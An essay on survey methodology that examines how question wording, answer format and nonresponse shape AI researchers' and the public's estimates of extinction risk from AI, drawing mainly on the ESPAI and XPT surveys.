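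A shift of about three points is small compared with the disagreement among researchers. The middle 90% of answers to the general version ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). But the shift can still change a headline. The share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% was 51.4% with the control version, as low as 41.2% among the direct extinction questions, and 38% for an "extremely bad" outcome in the question about long-run impact. A journalist could therefore correctly report either that most AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of something like extinction, or that most do not.

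The 2024 round of ESPAI could show whether the gap between the versions has lasted, but its results do not appear to have been published. Katja Grace replied in July 2025 to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that the results should be out soon. In November 2026, Kauk was still using the 2023 answers for comparison.

### Why the narrower question got higher answers

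The median doubled partly because people tend to give probabilities like these as round numbers, such as 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%. Suppose 51 people answer 5% and 50 answer 10%. The median is 5%. If one person switches from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, while the mean rises by only a twentieth of a percentage point. Something similar happened in ESPAI, where the share of answers at 10% or above only just passed one half with the control version. The mean is therefore a better guide to how far the wording moved opinion, and it rose by about a fifth. Round numbers do not explain this rise, because both groups could use them.

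Some respondents may have misread the control version as a conditional question. It asks for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" the outcome, which should mean the probability that people lose control and that this causes extinction or disempowerment. But someone could take the loss of control as given and estimate only how likely it is to end in catastrophe. A person who thinks loss of control has a 30% chance of happening, and a 20% chance of causing catastrophe if it does, would answer 6% on the intended reading and 20% on the conditional one.

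If such readers gave 40% on average and everyone else gave the general version's mean of 16.2%, about one reader in seven would be enough to raise the mean to 19.4% and produce the gap. The general version has a similar grammatical structure, but its ambiguity hardly matters because further advances in AI were close to certain. The conditional reading is therefore a good candidate explanation for the gap. AI Impacts tried to prevent misunderstandings by having people think aloud while taking drafts of the survey, but this might not reveal a mistake made by one reader in seven.

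The psychology of judgment offers another explanation. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. In this theory, each description has a certain amount of "support", meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If A describes an event and B describes its not happening, the judged probability of A is

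P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s stands for support. So far this is much like ordinary probability. The difference appears when somebody replaces a general description with a list of the ways in which the event could happen, which psychologists call unpacking. If A can happen in two separate ways, A₁ and A₂, the theory holds that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

An event can seem more likely when specific cases are listed than when it is given a general description, even though both wordings cover the same possibilities. For example, "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" tends to seem more likely than "death from an accident", because the list reminds readers of causes they might not otherwise have considered.

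The effect could be large for questions about AI. Suppose someone gives "AI causes extinction" a support of 1 and "AI does not cause extinction" a support of 19. Their judged probability of extinction from AI is 1/20, or 5%. If the question instead lists extinction through loss of control, through deliberate misuse and in some other way, and these parts have supports of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, their total is 2 and the judged probability is 2/21, or about 9.5%. The estimate almost doubles, although the person has learned nothing new about AI. Unpacking the other possibility, by listing ways humanity might avoid extinction, should lower the estimate.

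Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed the theory's main predictions. The effect was stronger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies. People surveyed about AI extinction have to judge probabilities, because there are no frequencies to judge.

Support theory fits the ESPAI result only loosely. The version of the question about loss of control names just one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The theory's inequality allows a single vivid part to have more support than a vague whole, and loss of control is a familiar and easily imagined danger. But the inequality does not imply that this must happen or specify when it would, so the theory makes the higher answers less surprising without having predicted them.

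Under support theory, the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found sums both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. The answers to a survey question about how likely humanity is to survive AI might therefore not add up to 100% with the answers to a question about extinction, and it is hard to predict whether the total would be too high or too low.

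Another randomised version of the question could help separate misreading from the effect of naming a cause. It might ask how likely it is "that humans will lose control of advanced AI and that this will cause" the outcome. If the mean fell to or below that of the general version, the conditional reading would be the likely explanation. If it stayed above, the mention of a cause would be the better explanation. The existing data cannot settle this because respondents were not asked how they understood the question.

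Unpacking can also occur in a survey that copies a question exactly. Kauk put ESPAI's general version, word for word, to 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Their median answer was 10%, compared with the researchers' 5%. But the same message also asked the models to choose the most likely cause from four, each given with examples: malicious use, competition between developers or countries, failures within organisations, and loss of control. The models therefore saw an unpacked description, which the ESPAI question did not include, when they gave their probability. If language models react to such lists as people do, the list may explain part of the difference. Kauk used only one prompt and suggests varying the wording to test how stable the answers are.

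### All tasks or all occupations

The largest wording effect in ESPAI 2023 concerns the automation of work. Some respondents estimated when HLMI would arrive, meaning machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, 69 years later. Both forecasts date from October 2023, and AI has advanced so much since then that they are poor evidence of what researchers believe today. The gap between them still shows how much a change of wording can move the answer.

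An occupation is made up of tasks, or is itself a complex task. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation. So the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, or at least very close to it. Under both definitions, respondents were supposed to consider feasibility, not adoption, so reluctance to replace human workers should not have affected their answers.

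The gap appeared in all three survey rounds. In 2016, the forecast was 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations, a gap of 77 years. In 2022, the forecast dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, a gap of 104 years. In the third round, the gap was 69 years.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the individual replies and found that the gap between tasks and occupations does not come from the way AI Impacts combined the answers either. Among respondents who gave a number of years, the median wait for a 50% chance was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. Among those who gave a probability for a fixed date, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. That fifteenfold difference is much larger than the one between any two versions of the extinction question.

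Because respondents were randomly assigned, the questions very likely caused the gap, but the two versions differed in several ways, so it is unclear which difference was responsible. Only the tasks version told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those who got the occupations version first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or ignored the instruction about adoption.

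The assumption about disruption can hardly explain much of the gap by itself. Suppose the chance of automation within 20 years is 30% without a major disruption of science and zero with one. For the overall chance to be 2%, respondents would have to think such a disruption more than 90% likely. This calculation is rough because it treats two medians as if they were one person's beliefs, but few researchers can have thought disruption that likely.

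The preliminary questions seem a likelier cause. Naming a job that will be hard to automate makes it easier to imagine some human work remaining, and support theory predicts that people who picture this alternative in more detail will assign a lower probability to full automation. Respondents most often named computer and mathematical jobs, followed by jobs in the sciences and healthcare. Someone who had just thought about why a mathematician or a nurse would be hard to replace might well give a later date than someone who had been thinking about "tasks" in the abstract. To test this, a survey would have to assign the preliminary questions and the definitions separately.

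Articles that cite the 2023 survey seldom report both dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 of them and found that seven gave at least one date. Six of these gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. Someone who relied on those articles would think that researchers expected full automation around the middle of this century, and would see little sign that answers to a similar question put it in the next century.

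The effect is so large that the researchers may not have had a settled opinion for the survey to measure. Adamczewski concedes that purists might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable", but thinks a combined estimate is still needed to make the results useful.

The gap also carries over to any estimate of extinction risk that starts from the chance of advanced AI arriving. An analyst might assume a 10% risk of extinction within 20 years if full automation happens in that period, and no risk otherwise. The 30% median for tasks then gives an overall risk of 3%, and the 2% median for occupations gives 0.2%.

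## Does the form of the answer change the number?

Respondents have to express their beliefs in some form, such as a percentage, odds, a year or a phrase. When the organisers of the XPT changed that form in a survey of the public, the median probability of extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000. Answers to the different versions of ESPAI's extinction question differed far less.

### From one in 50 to one in 30 million

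The organisers wanted a comparison group for their experts and superforecasters, so they recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The graduates answered in percentages, as the tournament's participants had. Their median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' and the experts'.

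The organisers then surveyed the same group again with a different form. It began with ten events and their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in "1-in-X" for each risk. The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

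In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, explained that people who give a low number often do not know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000. His team thought that some comparisons might help. The difference matters a great deal when weighing costs against benefits. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a chance of one in 30 million to about 270.

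### Separating the format from the examples

The second form replaced the percentage with "1 in X" and added the examples, so the difference in answers can't be attributed to either change alone. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about which mattered more. One argued that people mostly see percentages for events such as elections, with chances between 5% and 95%, and odds for events such as lotteries. Another expected the examples to have the larger effect through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen.

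An experiment with four groups could settle this, but the organisers filled only two of its cells:

| Median for AI extinction by 2100 | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 2% | Not tested |
| "1 in X" | Not tested | 1 in 30 million |

Researchers would assign new respondents to the four cells at random and give the examples in the matching format, so lightning would appear as 0.0003% in one cell and as 1 in 300,000 in another. Suppose the examples alone lowered the median from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5,000, a factor of 100, and the format alone lowered it to 1 in 50,000, a factor of 1,000. If the two effects multiplied, both changes together would give 1 in 5 million. The remaining factor of six, down to 1 in 30 million, would be an interaction, meaning that each change strengthened the other's effect.

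New respondents matter because the college graduates had already answered once, and some may have taken the second request, with its list of tiny probabilities, as a hint that their first answers were too high.

This group gave very small numbers even in the percentage box. On the original form, their median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.001%, or one in 100,000. Their later answer for 2100 was 300 times lower. They could not consistently have held both beliefs at once, because any extinction by 2030 is also an extinction by 2100.

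Karger's team also tried the second form without its rarest examples, and several respondents then chose the lowest number available. Karger says these people may be badly calibrated, or they may just be trying to say that the risk is very low. If the second explanation is right, their answers rank AI extinction at the bottom of whatever list they see, and the number itself means little.

The closest experiment on other risks suggests that the answer format and examples both affect estimates. In *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*, Persoskie and Downs (2015) had people estimate the likelihood of rare hazards on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The scale strongly affected the estimates in all three studies, and showing people the likelihoods of other risks did not weaken this effect. Those comparisons tended to reduce gross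 overestimates of rare events but changed estimates of more common events less.

Comparisons can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Luisa Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez raised the guess to one in 70,000. Karger said the answer was about one in 50,000. But Persoskie and Downs, like Karger, could check estimates against death statistics, which don't exist for extinction. Lower estimates are usually better for hazards known to be rare, but nobody can assume the same for AI.

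### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

By September 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute had not tried the second form on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the staff. The employee added that the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, because experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities.

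Superforecasters may have less need of a "1 in X" box, because some of them gave very small numbers unprompted when answering in percentages. Their highest estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero estimate.

Another reader replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the new form lowered superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and experts' ten thousandfold, the employee would be right that both groups were less affected than the public. But the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about one in 260,000 and the experts' 3% about one in 330,000, almost eliminating the well-known disagreement between the two groups.

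The Institute planned to look for better ways of eliciting low probabilities as one of its next steps. A reader's response, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, proposed recalculating the XPT results after excluding forecasters who handle small probabilities badly, or giving them less weight. Karger described a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, that uses questions with known answers, such as how often people die in unusual accidents. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not know whether this would hold up. Researchers would also need to show that a method that works for deaths from lightning works for an event with no precedent.

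### Does 5% mean something much smaller?

If changing the form of the answer can turn an estimate of 2% into one in 30 million, ESPAI's median of 5% may also be an artefact of the form it used. Katja Grace thinks this is unlikely and gives several reasons in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, some stronger than others.

Grace argues that someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, but who feels the answer should be a whole number, would naturally enter 0% or 1%. It is hard to see how they would get to 5%. Grace would not be surprised if many of the 0% and 1% answers stood for tiny fractions of a percent, but correcting them would not change the median and would barely change the mean.

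This argument about rounding is convincing, but some people may say 5% to mean "unlikely". Karger recalls a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%. The college graduates' median for extinction from any cause fell from exactly 5% to one in 15 million. This drop does not quite refute Grace, because a median does not show how each person's answer changed. In principle, those who first said 5% or more could have kept giving high answers while everyone else's fell to almost zero. Comparing each person's two answers would show whether this happened.

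Grace also asks what answers like 10% or 50% would mean if 5% stands for less than 1%. Would 10% mean less than 2%? Many researchers gave such answers, and it would be odd if they all meant minuscule chances. If only the 5% answers stood for something smaller, the true distribution would have many answers above 10% and few around 5%, which would be just as odd.

If the low answers are exaggerated, they could distort the median proportionally much more than the mean, which depends heavily on the high answers. At least 41.2% of respondents gave 10% or more to each of the direct extinction questions. Suppose these respondents meant what they answered, but everyone who gave a lower answer meant one in a million. The median would then be one in a million. The mean for the general version would fall from 16.2% but stay above 10%, because all the answers below 10% contribute less than six percentage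 points to it. As Grace says, such a sharp divide among researchers is implausible, but the survey doesn't rule it out.

Grace also pointed out in 2025 that, as far as she knew, researchers had observed the effect only once. That is a good reason to distrust the size of the effect, but a weaker reason to doubt that it exists, given what Persoskie and Downs found with ordinary hazards. Her stronger point is that even if the effect is real, the lower answers may be no more reliable than the higher ones, as the respondents who picked the bottom of the list show.

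Finally, Grace argues that people who think about AI risk for long enough will come across other examples of rare events. If such examples caused a large, lasting drop in estimates, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject should give lower numbers than other researchers. In ESPAI, their numbers were similar or somewhat higher. But people who already believe the risk is high have more reason to think about it, which could hide any lowering effect of the examples. Having once read about lightning deaths is also different from seeing the figure just above the answer box.

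In their paper on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect "might apply at some scale" to AI researchers, though the researchers' quantitative training might reduce it. The easiest test would be to give a random share of respondents in the next ESPAI a "1 in X" box.

### Answers of 0%, 1% and 50%

A percentage scale gives the same space to the step from 0% to 1% as to the step from 50% to 51%, which hardly changes the odds. But the step from 0% to 1% covers every probability below one in 100, including one in 200 and one in a million, and a respondent who answers in whole numbers has to round them all to 0% or 1%. Decimals solve this only for people who can keep track of the zeros, since one in 30 million is 0.0000033%.

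Rounding can also distort the mean. Suppose 100 people all believe a risk is one in a million, but five of them round it up to 1%. The mean is then about 0.05%, which is 500 times what everyone believes.

*US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, a report on American opinion about the Center for AI Safety's warning, found that the most common answer to its numerical question was about 1%. It estimates that 13% of the population would answer exactly zero. Taken literally, zero means that extinction from AI is impossible, a far stronger claim than most of these people probably wanted to make.

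Some people who answer 50% apparently mean "fifty-fifty" in the sense of having no idea. *Fifty-fifty=50%?* (Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, 1999) examined surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and found a suspicious spike at 50. The spike vanished when respondents could choose from a scale with marked options instead of filling in a blank.

In *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) treated the excess 50% answers as expressions of uncertainty and worked on ways to redistribute them over other values. *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018), a study of a representative Dutch sample, still describes the overuse of 50% as a typical finding.

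If 90 people average 5% and another ten write 50% because they have no idea, the mean for all 100 is 9.5%. Deleting every 50% would also distort the mean, since some people do think extinction is as likely as not. Researchers could ask those who answer 50% a follow-up question about whether they meant an even chance or were simply unsure. Without that follow-up, researchers can't tell how much of ESPAI's mean of 16.2% comes from people who were declining to guess.

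### Dividing 100% among five outcomes

ESPAI's question about long-run impact might discourage such answers, because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad and extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, compared with 14% to 19% for the three direct questions. Nearly every respondent answered both the five-outcome question and one of the direct questions, so differences between groups of people cannot explain the gap.

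One candidate is partition dependence, the tendency of people's probabilities to depend on how a question divides up the possibilities. People who are unsure tend to start by giving each option an equal share, and then adjust too little. With five options the equal share is 20%. A direct question has in effect only two, extinction or no extinction, so the equal share is 50%. If w is the weight a person gives to the equal share, n the number of options and b what the person would say without this pull, the answer is

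w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × b

With w at 24% and b at about 5.5%, the formula gives 16.2% for two options and 9% for five, which match the means for the general version and the five-outcome question. But it cannot describe every respondent. If everyone gave a weight of 24% to the equal share, nobody could answer the direct question with less than 12%, and half the respondents answered 5% or less. Partition dependence could explain the gap only if it affected some people strongly and most people hardly at all. Those who wrote 50% to mean "no idea" are likely candidates for a strong effect, since they would give each outcome 20% if they were equally unsure about five.

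The five-outcome question also shows respondents good outcomes alongside bad ones, and a high probability of disaster leaves less for the rest. It is about HLMI's overall impact, so harms and benefits may offset each other, while the direct questions are about one particular event. The direct questions also came at the end of the survey, after half the respondents had rated how worrying they found scenarios such as engineered viruses and authoritarian control.

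The previous year's results are hard to explain by format alone. In 2022 the mean was 14% for the five-outcome question and 15.7% for the general version, a gap of less than two points. A year later the gap was more than seven points, although neither format had changed. Only 149 people answered the general version in 2022, which gives its mean a standard error of 1.8 points, so chance may account for part of the change in the gap. Both versions had a median of 5% in both years, so if the format matters here, it matters mainly for people with high estimates.

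### Naming a year or naming a probability

ESPAI's organisers randomly assigned respondents one of two formats for questions about when AI will reach some milestone. Half the respondents gave the probability that AI would reach it within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half gave the number of years until that probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

Both formats sample the same curve, which rises from 0% towards 100% as the years pass. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years should write 50% next to "20 years" in one format and 20 years next to "50%" in the other. In the paper on the first ESPAI, Grace and colleagues call the formats logically equivalent apart from the points they sample, but report that respondents did not treat them as equivalent. They found the difference in all their prediction questions and in their pilot studies.

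In 2023, respondents who gave probabilities implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 34 years, while those who gave years implied a 50% chance within 17. The form of the answer doubled the estimated wait, though few readers would notice which form a survey used.

It is unclear why the two formats give different results. Asking for the year in which HLMI becomes 90% likely may lead respondents to assume that there is such a year, while asking for the probability within 50 years leaves room for doubt. The calculation may also contribute. If someone gives probabilities of 10%, 20% and 40% for the three fixed years, the researchers have to estimate that person's date for 50% by fitting a curve to the answers and extending it. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

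Nobody seems to have asked researchers for the year by which extinction becomes 5% likely. But the difference between naming years and giving probabilities still affects extinction estimates that depend on when advanced AI arrives, as does the gap between tasks and occupations. If the risk of extinction is 10% when HLMI arrives within 17 years and zero otherwise, researchers who named years imply an overall risk of 5%, because they gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by then. Those who gave probabilities reached 50% only at 34 years. If HLMI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, their answers imply a 29% chance within 17 years and an overall risk of 2.9%.

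### Words instead of numbers

Many opinion polls ask people to choose a phrase instead of giving a percentage. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44% of Americans thought it "somewhat" or "very" likely that AI would cause the end of the human race. In another American survey that year, 66% called extinction from AI within ten years "not at all likely", and 46% said the same about the next 50 years. When the XPT's organisers asked college graduates for a percentage, the median answer was 2% by 2100.

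The 44% and 2% figures do not contradict each other, because the first is a share of people and the second is a degree of belief. YouGov's question also had no deadline, while the other did. Even so, few people would ordinarily call a 2% chance "somewhat likely", so many who chose that phrase presumably either would have given a higher number or meant that the danger deserves attention.

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) note that two people can mean very different numbers by the same phrase. Some surveys fix this by printing a range next to each phrase. In ESPAI's questions about future AI systems, "unlikely" meant 10% to 40% and "even chance" 40% to 60%, which left everything under 10% for "very unlikely". On such a scale, ESPAI's median of 5% and the public's one in 30 million would both be "very unlikely". Verbal scales may therefore look more stable than numerical ones simply because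 they are too coarse to show the differences that matter most for extinction. They are still useful for tracking one population over time, as long as the phrases and the question stay the same.

### What an open question counts

The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* asks respondents to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, rather than to choose a number or phrase. The 24% is the share who mentioned AI, robots or computers. Someone who gives AI a 5% chance of causing extinction would be left out if they thought nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change were each likelier, while someone who gives it a one-in-a-million chance would be counted if they thought everything else was even less likely.

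University College London's 2025 survey of AI researchers, which had a 4% response rate according to AI Impacts, let respondents answer even more freely. About 3% of its more than 4,000 respondents named existential risk when they described their chief worry about AI. Unlike ESPAI's 5%, this figure is the share of respondents who named a particular worry, not an estimate of the danger.

If 100 researchers all put extinction from AI at 5% but worried more about false information because it is already here, none would name extinction as their chief worry, and the survey result would be 0%. If three of them came to worry most about extinction without changing their estimates, the result would be 3%. A person's chief worry depends on how likely a harm is, but also on how soon it might come, how bad it would be and whether anyone can do something about it. Because each respondent has only one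 chief worry, a new scandal over deepfakes could lower the share who name extinction even if nobody's estimate of its probability changed.

ESPAI's respondents gave both kinds of answer, and the two are compatible. Of the eleven scenarios they rated, the spread of false information concerned the most people, with 86% thinking it deserved substantial or extreme concern. In the same survey, over 40% gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly severe outcome.

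## Whose answers are counted?

A survey result describes the people who answered, who may differ from the people its organisers wanted to learn about. The organisers first limit the survey to a population, such as authors at certain conferences. Some of the people they invite never reply, and others skip questions or drop out before the end. Any of these causes nonresponse bias if the people whose answers are missing would have answered differently from the rest.

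About 85% of the researchers whom ESPAI contacted in 2023 did not reply, so its medians could in principle be far from the views of the field. The size of any gap depends mostly on why those researchers did not reply.

### From 21,800 names to 2,778 replies

Grace and colleagues started with the names of everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues. The number of people shrank at each step:

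| Step | People |
|---|---|
| Names collected | About 21,800 |
| Email address found | 20,066 |
| Email address working | 18,459 |
| Replied to the survey | 2,778 |
| Answered the question about long-run impact | 2,704 |
| Answered one of the three extinction questions | 2,637 |

The 15% response rate covers only authors with working addresses. Including the roughly 3,300 authors who never had a chance to take part, the rate is just under 13%.

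Surveying only published authors leaves out engineers who build AI systems without writing papers, and people who study AI policy. They would be missing even if everyone invited responded. The choice of venues seems to matter less. ESPAI's earlier rounds covered only NeurIPS and ICML, and when the organisers added four more venues in 2023, respondents from the original two had opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

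The organisers tried hard to get replies. They announced the survey in advance, sent most of the invitations on 15 October 2023, and followed them with four reminders before closing the survey on 24 October. In a pilot, they offered $50, or a donation of the same value, to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone.

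A response rate of 15% is fairly normal for a survey of this kind. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26% and suggests a rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. University College London's 2025 survey got more replies than ESPAI, from more than 90 countries, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. But its response rate was 4%, so the organisers must have contacted roughly 100,000 people.

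Extra replies reduce random error but not bias. Random error is already small in ESPAI, where the standard error of a percentage based on 2,704 answers is about one point at most. If worried researchers are twice as likely as others to reply, the survey will overstate how worried researchers are by just as much even if it invites ten times as many people.

### Few people left once they had started

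Dropping out can't have distorted ESPAI's results much. According to AI Impacts, 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and 90% answered even the most skipped question, about when machines could replace AI researchers. Some questions have far fewer answers than others because the organisers showed them to only a random subset of the sample, which does not cause bias.

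In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace considers the most pessimistic case, in which the 5% who left early were the least worried 5%, and the least worried 5% of those who remained skipped the extinction question. The true medians for the two kinds of question would then be the answers now at about the 47.5th and 45th percentiles, which are both still 5%.

People can also open a survey, look at it and leave. About 15% of those who looked at ESPAI's questions did this, which would be around 500 people. They could see only three pages before the survey required an answer, and extinction first came up on the third. Organisers may also discard answers. Grace and colleagues removed some forecasts of AI milestones because 196 participants had given probabilities that fell as the years passed, which is impossible because the chance that something has happened by a given year can't be lower for a later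 year.

All these losses are small next to the 15,681 people with working addresses who never replied.

### The worst case

In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from high-level machine intelligence. Let r be the response rate, s the share of respondents who gave such an answer, and q the share of nonrespondents who would have given one. The share among everyone invited is then

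rs + (1 − r)q

With r at 15% and s at 57.8%, the first term is about 9%, so the share among everyone could be anywhere from about 9%, if none of the nonrespondents would have given such an answer, to about 94%, if all of them would have. The share among everyone falls below half if q is less than about 49%, which is only nine percentage points lower than the share among respondents.

The replies alone therefore cannot show that most researchers at these venues see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The group's median could also be below 5%, since that happens if fewer than half would answer 5% or more. In the UCL survey, about 3% of respondents named existential risk as their chief worry, and the same calculation puts the share of the whole group anywhere from 0.1% to 96%.

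These limits are so wide because they allow for any answer from the people who did not reply. The values between them are not all equally plausible. The true share could be 9% only if all of the nearly 16,000 researchers who did not reply disagreed with the majority of those who did, even though both groups publish at the same conferences and often write papers together.

How far the survey could overstate concern depends on how much likelier worried researchers were to reply. If the true share of researchers who give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance is 40%, about 22% of them must have replied, compared with 11% of the others, to produce the observed 57.8%. That is a large difference for a survey whose invitation did not mention risk. If the true share is 50%, the response rates need only be about 17% and 13%. A gap of that size is quite possible, since men appear to have replied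 to the same survey at about 1.6 times the rate of women, for reasons that probably had little to do with extinction.

The claim that most AI researchers would answer 5% or more is therefore fragile, but the claim that many would is much safer. If only one in five nonrespondents would have given such an answer, the share among everyone invited would still be about 26%. Even if no nonrespondents would have, more than 1,500 published researchers did.

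A low response rate does not itself prove that a survey is biased. The error in the share is

(1 − r)(s − q)

which is zero if respondents and nonrespondents hold the same views, however few people reply. A high response rate can also hide a large bias. Suppose half of a group of 1,000 people agree with some statement, and 75% of those who agree reply to a survey but only 45% of those who disagree. The response rate is 60%, four times ESPAI's, but 62.5% of the replies agree. If 15% of each side had replied instead, the result would have been correct apart from chance.

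### Who stayed away, and why?

The most common suspicion about ESPAI is that people who worry about AI were keener to take it. Grace thinks this is probably true of professional AI safety researchers, a handful of whom wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. But the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction unless they recognised its organisers or remembered an earlier round. In 2022 Grace sent invitations under different names and logos, including those of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had warned about AI catastrophe for years. Every combination of logos got a response rate of 8% to 9% before most of the reminders were sent. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, because other parts of the invitation varied too.

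Better evidence comes from the respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. These people are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey because they felt strongly about the subject. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

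Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest of theirs. Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, about 53% of the remaining respondents would have done so too. An influx of deeply worried respondents is therefore a poor explanation for the headline result.

None of this can detect people who skipped the survey because its questions put them off. Scientific American reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected to the questions' "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective." A researcher who knew of earlier rounds and shared this view would have good reason to ignore the invitation. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, took part but later regretted it, and he might decline next time.

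It is hard to say how common such objections are. In 2024 the organisers gave people who did not want to take part a link for explaining why. Only 12 used it, and two of them mentioned consequences they expected from such research, namely that it might help advocates of slowing AI down and that long-term risks would draw attention away from systemic problems. Grace takes this to suggest that about 10% of nonrespondents might have such motives, though she doubts the share is that high.

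Suppose 10% of the nonrespondents in 2023 stayed away for these reasons, all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome a probability below 5%, and the other 90% thought like the respondents. Then 53% of everyone invited would have given it 5% or more, still a majority. If two in twelve nonrespondents were objectors, the share would be just under half. A sample of 12 is too small to distinguish between these two cases. People who explain why they refuse a survey may well also have stronger opinions than those who delete the email.

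Grace and colleagues also looked up demographic details for many nonrespondents. Women replied at about 66% of the overall rate, and those who did reply tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate. Those who did reply expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than other respondents and gave a higher median for extinction or disempowerment. Their underrepresentation would make the survey's estimate of the risk too low, whereas most critics suspect it is too high.

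### What reweighting can correct

Once organisers know that a group is underrepresented, they can give its replies more weight. Suppose women make up 10% of the authors invited. If they reply at 66% of the overall rate, they make up only 6.6% of respondents. Each woman's reply then gets a weight of about 1.5 (10 ÷ 6.6), and each man's gets about 0.96 (90 ÷ 93.4).

Such a correction would hardly change ESPAI's results. Suppose 48% of the women and 58.5% of the men who replied gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. These shares are invented, but they average to the observed 57.8% across all respondents. Weighting by gender would lower that figure to about 57.5%. Giving more weight to people educated in Asia would probably raise it again.

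Reweighting works only if, within each group, the people who reply have similar views to those who do not. If worried men and worried women are both twice as likely to reply as their less worried colleagues, weighting by gender will not correct the overrepresentation of worried people. To correct it, the organisers would need to know how worried the nonrespondents were, but they have no survey answers from them.

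Public information about the people invited could help survey organisers judge whether concern about AI affected who replied. Many researchers have signed open letters about the dangers of AI, and others have published papers on AI safety. If 4% of respondents and 2% of nonrespondents had signed such a letter, the organisers would have evidence that worried researchers replied more often, and could weight the answers to correct for it. This method would still miss researchers who worry privately, as well as sceptics, because fewer open letters have expressed their views.

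### Paying some people much more

A better test would be to persuade some of the people who usually don't respond to answer. Grace suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 and estimating the effect. The organisers would have to choose at random who gets the larger offer, so that any difference in the results comes from the payment.

Suppose the surveyors offer $300 to 1,000 randomly chosen authors and 450 reply, of whom 234 (52%) give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. About 150 of the 450 would presumably have replied for $50 as well. If they resemble ESPAI's usual respondents, 57.8% of them, or about 87 people, gave that answer. The other 147 people who gave it are then 49% of the 300 who replied only because of the larger payment, a lower share than among the usual respondents.

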